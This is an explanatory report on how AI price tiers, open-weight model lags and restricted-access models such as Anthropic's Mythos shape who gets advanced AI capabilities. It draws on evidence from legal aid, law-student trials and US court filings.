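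Suppose ten people in each of two countries would use 100, 50, 30, 20, 10, 10, 5, 5, 5 and 5 units of reasoning a month if they subscribed. In the rich country, the five heaviest users think a subscription is worth $20, and they average 42 units each. In the poor country, only the heaviest user can justify the cost, so the average subscriber uses 100 units. The average subscriber uses more than twice as much reasoning in the poor country, but total use is 100 units there and 210 in the rich country.

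OpenAI acknowledges in its note on methods that Plus users in lower-income markets may use ChatGPT more intensively than the average resident. A fairer comparison would count reasoning across the whole population, including people who use only the free plan or don't use ChatGPT at all.

Evidence from free products avoids part of the problem, because price doesn't select their users the way it selects Plus subscribers. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) studied a major free chatbot and found that people in low- and middle-income countries used it relatively more for school and work, and less for leisure, than people in rich countries. These users were still early adopters, though, and in a poor country early adopters may be mostly students and professionals with good internet access.

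Language was another barrier, as a disproportionate share of use was in English, but that may be changing. OpenAI reports that people who mainly use other languages now make up more than half of active ChatGPT users, and that weekly users have grown fastest, in percentage terms, in the least developed countries. Most of this growth is probably on free plans, which give students in Lahore and London the same small model, but only the student in London is likely to easily afford $20 a month for a stronger one.

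## How long does it take for the best capabilities to become cheap?

A student in Lahore who can't afford today's best model will probably be able to use one as good for little or no money within a year or two. By then, a student in London may be paying for something better. The capability lag is the time between when a capability first appears in a frontier model and when it becomes available free or at a low price. How much this lag matters depends on how long it lasts and how far frontier models advance in the meantime.

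### Why prices fall and rise at the same time

Gundlach and colleagues found that between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, while the price of getting the best score available rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

A made-up example shows how both can be true. The table gives the lowest price per question at which any model reaches each score.

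| Score | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| 60% | $2.00 | $0.20 |
| 70% | No model reaches it | $8.00 |

Every score that was possible last year now costs a tenth as much, so matching last year's record of 60% costs 20 cents instead of $2. But the record is now 70%, and reaching it costs $8, four times what the record cost last year.

To measure the fall, Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price for those tokens at the time. They then fitted the equation

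log(price) = a + b × score + c × time,

where c shows how fast the price changes while the score stays the same. (They first stretched the score scale so that gains near 0% and 100% count for more.) Their main estimate leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score. To measure the rise, they tracked the cost of running each new record holder. Each test had only five to seven of those, so the 3-to-18 range is rough.

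Prices fell fastest for the newest capabilities. On the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest.

Other estimates of the overall fall in price vary widely. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) puts it at 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, across five tests of maths, science and games. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an extreme example. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series needed about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA-Diamond. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about 0.04 cents a question. At 13-fold a year, a fall that large would take more than two and a half years.

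Zhu (2026) finds in *The Price of Intelligence* that prices for a given quality only about halved each year. Part of the difference probably comes from which models' prices the studies track. Roodman looks for the cheapest way to reach a score, while Zhu's index covers more than 3,000 models, including many that are poor value. The choice of tests matters too. When Zhu left out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data, the estimated annual rate changed by two thirds.

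Zhu also found that the price of any one model fell by only about 10% a year, so most of the savings go to people who switch to a newer model. ChatGPT users switch whenever OpenAI changes the model behind their plan, but a business that built its software around an older model may keep paying the old price. The price of a completed task stopped falling because the number of tokens that reasoning models used grew faster than token prices fell.

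### Why cheap models might catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will bring cheap models close to the best ones. They measure a model by its loss, which is how badly it predicts text. Loss depends on the computing used in training, C:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155).

No amount of computing removes the 1.7. Ten times as much computing removes only about 30% of the rest.

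The paper compares a frontier company with a "meek" developer who never spends more than $1,000 on training. Better chips and algorithms multiply what a dollar buys by about 3.9 a year for both of them. The company also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 a year, so its effective computing grows 14-fold. If both start with 100 units of removable loss, the gap between them after t years is

100 × (3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)).

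The gap peaks at about 24 units after a little over three years. After ten years it is down to 10 units, even though the company is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the developer.

Most people use a model that someone else has trained, and the paper is even more optimistic about them. A fixed budget per token pays for a larger model every year, and a model ten times larger corresponds to a hundred times more training compute. If the price falls by a factor of r each year, the user's effective compute grows by a factor of 2.8 × r² a year, while the frontier's grows by a factor of 2.8 × 5. The user therefore catches up eventually if r is above √5, or about 2.2. The paper assumes that the price falls ninefold each year. Roodman's 13-fold fall is also well above the threshold, but Zhu's, at about 2.1, is just below it. At Zhu's rate, the user would never quite catch up, although the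 gap in loss would still shrink eventually.

The argument depends on models learning from a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds when models are trained with reinforcement learning or on data they generate themselves, as reasoning models increasingly are. They also accept that a tiny difference in loss could decide a contest between two agents, and that large developers keep their lead longer on tasks with many steps.

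The paper's own check of the theory gave mixed results. On a broad knowledge test, models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens moved much closer to the best models overall. But with model size as a rough substitute for training cost, the gap seemed constant or growing. The convergence in the price comparison may also be partly due to the test, since no model can score above 100%.

### What DeepSeek-R1 did to the price of reasoning

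Competition can also close a price gap. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compares the prices of reasoning models and ordinary ones. In the last quarter of 2024, reasoning models cost about 19 times as much per input token. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, at $0.55 per million input tokens, while OpenAI was charging $15 for its o1 model. That quarter, reasoning models cost about half as much as ordinary ones. A quarter later, they were again more expensive, at 23 times the price of ordinary models.

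Du concludes that the premium came from market power, because nobody could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. R1 does show that reasoning didn't have to cost $15, but not how much of OpenAI's price was profit, because DeepSeek may have had a more efficient model or accepted a loss. Du's figure for early 2025 is R1's own price, and the series seems to have rebounded because costlier models launched in the next quarter, not because R1 became expensive. Companies could still charge a lot for better reasoning after R1 made one level of it cheap.

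Open-weight models limit prices because any company with suitable hardware can host them, so hosts must compete. An AI company can charge much more than those hosts only while its model does something theirs can't. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes this year's plunge in token prices to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. But the companies' own light models also lower prices, which is why Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks open models threaten frontier companies less than they appear to.

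### How far behind are open-weight models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a proprietary model on public sale first reached the same score. When the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Since 2024, most flagship open-weight models have launched two to six months behind.

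The table compares this estimate with those in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), *How far behind are open models?*, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best US open-weight model (Amazon Ergo), 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
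| General capability index, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Tasks of 8 to 12 hours, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Judging furniture assembly from photos, September 2026 | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Nine tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Eight tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

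The longer lag on private questions suggests that some developers tune open-weight models to well-known tests. For ordinary use, six months or more is probably a better guess than three. Epoch AI also used a lenient rule for its four-month figure, counting an open-weight model as caught up once the older model is no longer significantly better. If the open-weight model has to score higher, the lag is six months. All these lags start when a company releases a model, so they leave out any time the company spent using it privately.

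Most people can use the largest open-weight models only through a host, because the models take too much hardware to run at home even though they can be downloaded. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) estimates that running an uncompressed model the size of GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, takes about ten H100 data-centre chips. But in August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

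### Why the gap might last

The difference in ability can grow even if the lag stays the same length. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. A four-month lag now amounts to nearly 5 points, up from about 2.

In Mozilla's analysis, closed models can handle tasks that would take a person about 12 hours, and that length doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months means open-weight models can handle tasks of about 7 hours. If the lag stayed the same for a year, closed models would reach 54 hours and open-weight models 31, so the difference would grow from 5 hours to 23. But Mozilla also finds that task length doubles faster for open-weight models, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in less than a year.

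Long tasks also take a lot of inference compute, which someone has to pay for each time. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this cost burden will last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that it fades quickly. In its most optimistic example, a software job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it costs $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that. Epoch AI also warns that small models trained to imitate large ones may do better on tests than in real work.

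Closed models could keep their lead by learning from their users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that the big labs may train directly on user feedback, while open-weight models take over more repetitive work. A company with few users would find it hard to copy that training.

Scarce hardware is another reason to expect tiers to last. Phillips reports that the cost of renting AI chips rose in 2026 while token prices fell. Memory now makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and Matsuoka doesn't expect much new memory production until 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents at once, which is one for every 50 to 250 people in the world. The same memory could instead run billions of agents that use efficient open models, possibly enough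 for nearly everyone to have one.

A chip shortage is less likely to stop older capabilities from getting cheaper. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut prices about threefold a year, while better hardware cuts them only about 1.4-fold.

Matsuoka expects the market to split like the car market, into a small luxury segment and a cheap mass market. He forecasts that training a frontier model will cost $18 billion to $38 billion by 2030, while copying the previous generation's abilities will cost about $5 million. In May 2026, Anthropic earned about 42% of the revenue on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, from 11% of the tokens. Its customers therefore paid nearly six times as much per token as everyone else on the service. Matsuoka gives a combined 38% chance to two scenarios in which top companies keep a lasting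 premium, and 25% to an industry crash. These odds are a personal judgement.

Du's price history also suggests a lasting premium for flagship models. Prices halved about every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-range models, while flagship prices showed no steady trend. But Du sorts models partly by price and sets the flagship threshold at $5 per million input tokens. A top model that launched at $4 could therefore be left out of the flagship group, which would hide some of the fall in top-model prices.

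### What free users got from 2024 to 2026

ChatGPT's free plan provides a rough test of these arguments. In 2023, only paying subscribers could select GPT-4. In May 2024, OpenAI gave free users limited access to its new flagship, GPT-4o, at launch. Paying users got its first reasoning models that September, and free users got a reasoning model, o3-mini, four and a half months later, on 31 January 2025. R1 had come out 11 days earlier, so competition may have affected the terms, although OpenAI must already have been building o3-mini.

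Price was then no longer the main barrier to basic reasoning, but few free users selected it before GPT-5 introduced automatic switching in August 2025. Free users again had limited access to the newest flagship at launch. They have since fallen further behind paying users, because OpenAI stopped the automatic switching in December 2025 and moved free users to Luna in August 2026.

Free users are much better off in absolute terms. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Luna and Haiku 5.5 now both beat the late-2025 system that cost $30 a task, although free users may not get the settings used for those scores. The best paid models are still more than 30 points ahead.

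Subscription prices haven't followed the rising cost of achieving record scores. Access to OpenAI's best model cost $20 a month in 2023 and $200 at the end of 2024, and is now included in a $100 plan. Part of the increase in cost doesn't show up in a flat fee, because a company can limit use of an expensive model instead of raising the price.

### When does a lag do harm?

A lag does the most lasting harm when the other side of a negotiation has a newer model. If a landlord's agent is always six months ahead of the tenant's, the tenant's agent could improve every year and still lose a similar share of each bargain, because the landlord's agent improves too. In Project Deal, people with the weaker model got worse prices even though both models were recent.

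The lag before free models catch up can harm people with deadlines, but only if their problem needs something that today's free models can't do. A tenant with a hearing in ten days can't wait six months for a better free model, but doesn't need to if the current one can already spot that the eviction notice came late. As free models improve, fewer routine cases should need the newest models, though difficult ones still will.

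Early access can also give people an advantage that lasts after others get the same capabilities. Suppose a consultant gets a new agent four months before a rival and learns to produce 2% more with it each month. When the rival gets the agent, the consultant is about 8% ahead, and stays ahead if both learn at the same speed. The lead would shrink if the rival could copy the consultant's methods, or if the next model needed less skill to use.

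Waiting can be the better choice for work with no competitor and no deadline. Suppose Epoch AI's $50,000 software job would earn a small business $10,000 a year. Waiting one year would forgo $10,000 in earnings but save $45,000, because the price would fall to $5,000. Waiting a second year would forgo another $10,000 and save only $4,500 more, so the business would do best to buy after one year.

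## Which capabilities are reserved for approved organisations?

Good models become cheaper over time, but some capabilities, mainly in cybersecurity and laboratory biology, are closed to most people at any price. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, the best-documented restricted-access model, costs the same per token as Fable, but nobody can use it directly without the company's approval. People rarely need that approval to get help with a lease, a blood test or an essay.

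### One model with two levels of access

In April 2026, Anthropic gave the first version, Mythos Preview, only to members of a programme called Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) reported that in the weeks before that release, the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are security flaws unknown to the software's maker. An attacker could use the same ability to break into systems. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the restriction gave defenders time to fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached attackers.

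Newswav's *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic first gave access to around 50 partners, mostly US companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. By late May, these partners had found more than 10,000 serious weaknesses. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries.

For about two months, nobody outside the programme could use a model of this class. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic at first considered no existing safeguards sufficient, but released a public version, Fable 5, less than three months later. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check for dangerous requests and answers. In most Claude apps, if a classifier flags a cybersecurity request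 to Fable 5.2, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and Opus 5 answers flagged biology requests. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports separate scores for Fable and Mythos only where Fable's safeguards intervene. On a set of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Mythos scored 76.3%, compared with 67.6% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Ordinary subscribers can't turn those safeguards off, so the gap between what they can use and Mythos on security work is probably larger than these scores show.

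### Who can apply now?

Access to Mythos is much wider than it was in April. Since October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels, all of which include it.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks and the tools for them | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
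| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| How they pay | Any paid plan, or the API | Enterprise plan or API | Enterprise plan or API |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Free users can't apply for access to Mythos, and approved Pro subscribers have to buy usage credits to use it. On Max and Ultra, Mythos and Fable share the same half of the weekly allowance.

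Individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID, and organisations provide a business registration number. The programme accepts passports and national identity cards, and its rules don't list eligible countries, so the basic level seems open to people outside the United States. The US government helps review every application for the top level, which may make it harder for foreign organisations to get in. One route is specifically for US public-sector security teams. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced on 30 November that these teams, once verified, could use Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's government cloud.

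Biologists waited longer for access. In August, Anthropic still limited researchers in biology and chemistry to Opus models, because Fable blocked professional questions about biology and drug development. At the time, the company was enrolling the first participants in an access programme set up with the US government. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing biomedical research could apply for Mythos through a Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval for security work doesn't loosen the biology safeguards.

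Since August, Claude Enterprise customers have had indirect access to Mythos through Claude Security, which scans their code and suggests fixes. Anthropic considers this less risky because customers receive a list of flaws and fixes but can't ask the model to build an attack. The company also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, much of which is maintained by volunteers.

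OpenAI also restricts some access, though less is publicly documented. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reports that Sol began as a preview for trusted partners and selected organisations. That restriction was temporary, and a newer Sol now comes with the $20 ChatGPT plan. OpenAI also runs a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes joining it and finds Anthropic's programme similar. OpenAI's specialist model, GPT-6 Cyber, scored 61% on CyScenarioBench, but the two companies' models were tested on different tasks, so this score can't be compared with Mythos's.

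### How the US government took Fable offline

The export controls that led Anthropic to shut off Fable for everyone in June also applied to Mythos. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department issued the order on national security grounds. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known US use of this kind of export control.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the directive arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and gave no details of the security concern.

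Anthropic argued that the report behind the order showed only minor flaws, which weaker public models could also find. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. This account comes from a company that had just lost its newest product. The government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence, so its case is hard for outsiders to judge.

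Some US organisations got Mythos back after the government approved it on 26 June, while foreign partners were still waiting at the end of the month. Fable returned for everyone on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless programming requests more often, so it affects programmers with no interest in security. Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to major new models and their safeguards.

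A tenant preparing for a hearing could still use Opus 4.8 during those 19 days. A foreign business that had built its software around Fable remained at risk afterwards, because no subscription or contract with Anthropic could protect it from another order.

### Is early access an economic privilege?

Axios calls early access a "status marker" and describes a hierarchy that runs from free users up to insiders testing models the public can't use. The stronger objection is that early access helps chosen companies win business, since status alone does other people little harm.

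Investors seemed to think Mythos could affect who made money from security. Fortune reported that shares in seven security companies, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, fell by 5% to 11% after news of the model came out. Those two were among the first Glasswing partners, and their access could help them adapt to the threat better than competitors with weaker tools.

Yet much of the benefit reaches people who never use the model. If Microsoft uses Mythos to fix a flaw in Windows, the update is an absolute gain, because it protects someone on a free Claude plan as well as someone at Microsoft. By contrast, a consultancy that uses Mythos to win contracts from an unapproved competitor has a positional advantage, which doesn't benefit the people it outbids.

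The current rules still favour established firms in some ways. A testing firm without industry accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. Firms need separate approval to serve clients and can't yet offer products that let customers prompt the model. Anthropic added Mythos to its own Claude Security on 21 August, when the model was only "coming soon" to partners' tools. This gave Anthropic an early advantage over companies that needed its permission, although it had a plausible safety reason for limiting what customers could do.

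### What competition can and can't erode

Economists call it foreclosure when a company weakens its competitors by using its control over something they need. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models an AI company that sells access to developers and also competes with them through its own app. The company can give developers slower or less reliable service than its own app gets. This wins customers for the app but loses fees from developers who leave. Giving developers worse service therefore pays when the app is very profitable, and pays less when developers can easily switch suppliers.

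Withholding a whole model is a separate tactic, which Besanson describes with two numbers. The first, τ, is the capability gap:

τ = (restricted model's capability − public model's capability) / restricted model's capability.

If the restricted model scores 80 on a test and the public one scores 60, τ is 20/80, or 0.25. The second number, κ, is the share of paying customers who can't use the restricted model. If τ is zero, excluded customers lose nothing, and if κ is zero, every customer has the better model. When both are above zero, raising either one increases the company's gain.

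For Mythos Preview in cybersecurity, Besanson estimates τ at 0.25 to 0.40 and κ at 0.95. The product is therefore between

0.25 × 0.95 = **0.24** and 0.40 × 0.95 = **0.38**.

Besanson suggests that regulators look closely when the product exceeds 0.2 and the company hasn't adequately explained itself. The estimate of κ looks too low, since the paper counts about 12 partners and more than 300,000 business customers, which would put κ above 0.999. Correcting it barely changes the product, but it shows a weakness in the measure, which counts every business customer without access to Mythos as excluded, including those with no use for a tool for attacking power grids. Most customers will never apply, so κ could stay close to 1 even if Anthropic approved everyone who needed access.

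The figures for Google and OpenAI combine features that require approval with features reserved for more expensive plans. A discount would help only with the second kind.

In Besanson's model, competition can erode an advantage in speed or reliability because other companies can match the service, but an advantage from withholding an AI model lasts until the company releases it. That holds for competition between public models, since a cheaper alternative to Opus doesn't give anyone access to Mythos. But Besanson's model includes only one AI company, so it can't show what happens when another company builds something equally strong. In October, open-weight models were about six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, models that anyone can download would by now be close to what Glasswing's partners had in April. Competition can therefore shorten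 the partners' head start, though rejected applicants still can't use the best current model.

Besanson considers a company's safety case for a restriction presumptively legitimate if the company publishes its reasons, admits everyone with a comparable need and sets out the conditions for wider release. Anthropic met this standard in April, partly because it had admitted competitors such as Google. Besanson roughly estimates that the net effect of such restrictions in cybersecurity is between $5 billion of harm and $5 billion of benefit a year, so the estimate doesn't show whether they are worthwhile.

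### Should access narrow as models improve?

Toh and Jain (2026), by contrast, argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that access should narrow as a system becomes more capable and risky, and that regulators should decide who gets it. The public could freely use deliberately limited systems for learning. Researchers and businesses would register for stronger ones, and only vetted organisations could use frontier models. A system would be given a tier for each of four criteria (capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and safety record), and the highest tier would apply.

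Anthropic restricts particular topics, while Toh and Jain would restrict whole models. Their most autonomous category includes systems that can create subagents. Fable 5.2 can direct hundreds of them, so it would probably be open only to vetted organisations. A tenant could then no longer buy Fable's answer to a harmless question about an eviction notice. Students would lose access too, because Toh and Jain say that an educational purpose can't lower the tier a model's capability requires.

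In return, regulators would depend less on classifiers that sometimes misclassify requests, and could trace misuse to an identified organisation. Toh and Jain would also ban public downloads of frontier models, because nobody can withdraw a copy once it has been downloaded. The ban would remove some of the competition that makes older capabilities cheap. Their proposal also relies on regulators giving better reasons than the Commerce Department gave in June.

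### How far do the limits reach ordinary questions?

Anthropic's restrictions barely affect legal questions, since the tenant's lease involves neither hacking nor biology. They also don't target most patients' questions about symptoms or test results. Someone asking about a dangerous infection could trigger a classifier by mistake, but would still get an answer from Opus 5, which scored within two points of Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index at maximum effort. The restrictions affect laboratory scientists more, because the safeguards cover their everyday work.

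For lawyers and doctors, confidentiality may be a bigger obstacle than blocked topics. By default, Anthropic stores Fable conversations for 30 days to monitor them for misuse. Only eligible customers can use Fable without this storage. A large law firm or hospital can probably get an exemption more easily than a lawyer working alone, who may have to keep some client files out of Fable despite paying for it. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data on infrastructure they control while Anthropic's software checks it.

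In education, the limits mostly affect people studying security, biology or chemistry. A university can apply for security access as an organisation, including for authorised attacks if it meets the requirements. Someone teaching themselves can apply only for defensive work and needs a paid account.

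## Do AI price tiers widen the gap in access to legal help?

Anyone can ask an AI model about a lease, so price and skill matter more in law than permission does. Price tiers could widen the gap between people who can and can't afford good legal help, but none of the main trials or court studies compares case outcomes for people on free and paid plans. The closest evidence comes from experiments with law students and legal aid staff, and from US court records. It suggests that AI has helped many more people start lawsuits, but not that a larger share of them win.

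### The gap before AI

Low-income Americans get no help, or not enough, with 92% of the civil legal problems that substantially affect them, according to the Legal Services Corporation's *Low-Income Americans Face Immense Justice Gap*. The corporation, which funds free legal aid for problems such as evictions and debts, based the figure on a survey of about 5,000 adults for *The Justice Gap* (2022).

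Cost explains only part of this gap. People seek help for just a quarter of these problems, according to the Pennsylvania Legal Aid Network's *LSC Releases New Report*. Among those who had not sought help for at least one problem, 46% gave cost as a reason. Free help is also limited. The offices turn away 49% of requests and fully resolve 56% of the problems they take on, so only about 29% of requests (0.51 × 0.56) end with the problem fully resolved.

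### What professional legal AI costs

Law firms can buy AI products built for legal work, which cost far more than a general assistant. The table compares three of these products with two consumer plans. The legal prices come from Vaquill, which sells a competing product.

| Product | Price per user a month | Smallest purchase reported |
|---|---|---|
| Harvey | $1,200 to $2,000 or more | About $360,000 (25 users for a year) |
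| Legora | $300 to $800 | About $30,000 (10 users for a year) |
| CoCounsel Legal, from Westlaw's owner | $225 to $400 or more | None given |
| Claude Max | $100 | $100 |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | $20 |

Harvey doesn't publish its prices, and Bind Legal, another vendor, reports that Harvey called one outside estimate "wildly off". LEGALFLY's *Harvey AI pricing* found that Harvey's own calculator for companies' legal departments implied $288 to $500 per employee. The same page describes a buyer at a 100-lawyer firm who was quoted $1,200 per user, or $2,400 with access to the Lexis legal database. Large customers may pay less than the reported prices, since Sacra's *$100M/year Harvey for the rest of the world* describes heavy discounting by Harvey and Legora.

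The minimum order can matter more to a small firm than the price per user. Five lawyers could all use Claude Max for a total of $6,000 a year, but a standard Legora contract would cost them at least $30,000 and leave half the seats unused. Vaquill reports that both companies now also sell metered use, which may give small firms a cheaper option.

The extra money doesn't necessarily buy better reasoning. Sacra describes Legora as a workspace built on top of frontier models, so a lawyer with a $100 plan may be using an equally strong model. That lawyer lacks the software around the model, such as tools for reviewing contracts in Microsoft Word, and the legal database that some products include. Above the Law's *Lessons from the ABA's Second Report* (2025) still warns of a split into technology "haves" and "have-nots", because many of the most advanced legal tools cost too much for small firms.

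### Which lawyers use AI

General assistants have spread to firms of every size. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) cites surveys by the legal software company Clio in which 71% of solo lawyers, 75% of small firms and 86% of mid-sized firms used AI. Many of the small firms' tools were ordinary consumer products.

The gap is wider for specialist products. Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026) reports that all 40 firms with at least 500 lawyers that gave details used legal-specific AI in 2025. LawSites' *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) describes a survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals, most of them at firms with five lawyers or fewer, which found that only 34% of firms had adopted legal-specific AI.

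Only 24% of those professionals called cost a significant barrier, while 46% named data security. More than half (54%) said their firm offered no training in responsible AI use and had no plans to. A lower price would not fix the security concerns or the lack of training.

In a 2025 survey of 112 legal aid professionals for Everlaw's *The AI Advantage*, 74% said they used AI at work. Cost ranked fourth of five obstacles to using it, behind privacy, unreliable answers and professional ethics. Everlaw sells legal software, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to respond.

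### What trials with lawyers and students found

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), the first randomised trial of AI in legal analysis, found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. The least skilled students gained the most.

A later trial, reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), compared OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview with Vincent AI, a legal product that looks up sources before it answers. Each of the 127 students completed six tasks, such as writing to a client or analysing a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit (Law Quadrangle, 2025). They did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, and the researchers randomly assigned the tools to the tasks.

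LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) gives the preprint's results. The general reasoning model, o1-preview, raised the quality of students' work by about 10% to 28% on four of the six tasks, and the legal product raised it by 8% to 15%. Students using o1-preview also produced deeper analysis on three tasks. Both tools saved time on five tasks, but neither improved the quality of a non-disclosure agreement. The evidence on accuracy was mixed.

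The model o1-preview, which was already available to ChatGPT subscribers, gave students larger gains than a specialist product did. Comparison with GPT-4 also suggests that reasoning improves legal work, although the two models were tested in separate trials. Free ChatGPT users now have a reasoning model too, so this benefit may no longer require a subscription. The o1-preview trial didn't measure how much a lawyer would gain today by moving from Luna to Astra or Fable.

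Some of that gain might disappear when people edit the model's work. TaxProf Blog reports that in an experiment with law students by Bednar and colleagues (2026), using AI early in a project improved weak first drafts but made the best ones worse. Merali found the same narrowing between weak and strong work among consultants.

AI models do well on general legal questions without an editor. In a study that Stanford University (2026) describes, law professors wrote 40 questions that a contract law student might ask, answered them, and judged human and AI answers without knowing who had written each one. The AI systems did about as well as the best human instructor. A tenant's problem is harder in one respect, because nobody has selected the relevant facts. A tenant who doesn't mention the date on the notice could get a well-reasoned answer that misses the best defence.

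Support in using AI tools can make more difference than access to them. Chien and Kim (2025), in *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, gave 91 legal aid staff paid AI tools for up to two months. A randomly chosen group also received "concierge" support, including office hours and examples from colleagues. Law360's *Study Sees Promise for Gen AI Tools in Closing Justice Gap* reports that 88% of this group described positive effects, compared with 62% of those with only the tools.

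Price can't explain that 26-point difference, because everyone had paid access. Women in the study had been far less likely than men to use AI beforehand, but by the end the two groups' results were statistically indistinguishable. All of these results are self-reported by staff, so they don't show whether clients got better outcomes.

### More people are suing without a lawyer

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. People representing themselves accounted for about 11% of cases from 2005 to 2022 and 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of these cases rose from an average of about 23,000 a year to 41,490. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports another 29,323 in 2026 by May.

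AI probably caused much of this increase. The increase came mostly in simpler cases, such as civil rights and consumer credit, where writing the complaint is a large part of the work. Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 200 complaints from each year, including some by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 filed before 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. But everyone gained access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there is no comparison group without it.

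Most of the extra filings come from people who paid the court fee. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, analysed about 2.8 million federal filings and found a similar rise in plaintiffs without lawyers, from 4,152 a quarter before ChatGPT to 6,423 afterwards. The share who had the fee waived because they couldn't afford it fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Those figures imply that fee-waiver cases rose by about 31%, from about 1,760 to 2,310 a quarter, while cases from plaintiffs who paid the fee rose by about 72%.

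Shah and Levy found that fewer than 1% of self-represented cases that ended within six months were clear wins, both before and after AI tools spread. The share that settled rose from about 20% to 23%, but the number of cases grew so much that settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. More people may therefore be getting something from going to court, but the records don't show how much.

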